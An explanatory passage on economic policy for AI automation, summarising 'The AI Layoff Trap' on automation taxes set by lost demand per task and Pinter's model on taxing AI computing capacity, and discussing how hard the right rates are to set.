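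*The AI Layoff Trap* compares six policies and finds that only a tax on automation fully corrects the problem the paper describes. A tax on profits from capital does not change how much firms automate, because the most profitable choice before the tax is still the most profitable after it. The right tax on each automated task equals the lost demand that falls on other firms, *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*), where *ℓ* is the total demand lost per task and *N* is the number of firms. With the example figures, that is 17.5% of a worker's wage when there are two firms and 30% when there are seven. The revenue could pay for retraining, which would raise displaced workers' incomes and reduce the tax needed later.

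Pinter's model gives some support for a tax on AI capacity, since people in the model are better off when firms move a little money from capacity to checking. Computing capacity is also easier to measure than harm. But firms with reliable systems would pay the tax at the same rate as firms with dangerous ones.

Nobody knows the right rate for any of these taxes. *The AI Layoff Trap* sets its rate by lost spending, not by harm from errors, so a government couldn't just use the same rate for a tax aimed at errors. That tax would have to reflect how much business a firm loses by waiting and how much of the harm it already pays for, and both differ between markets. A monopolist that already pays for all the harm it does should owe nothing. Charging it the same 3 million would stop it from using even a perfect system, because the system would save it only 2 million.
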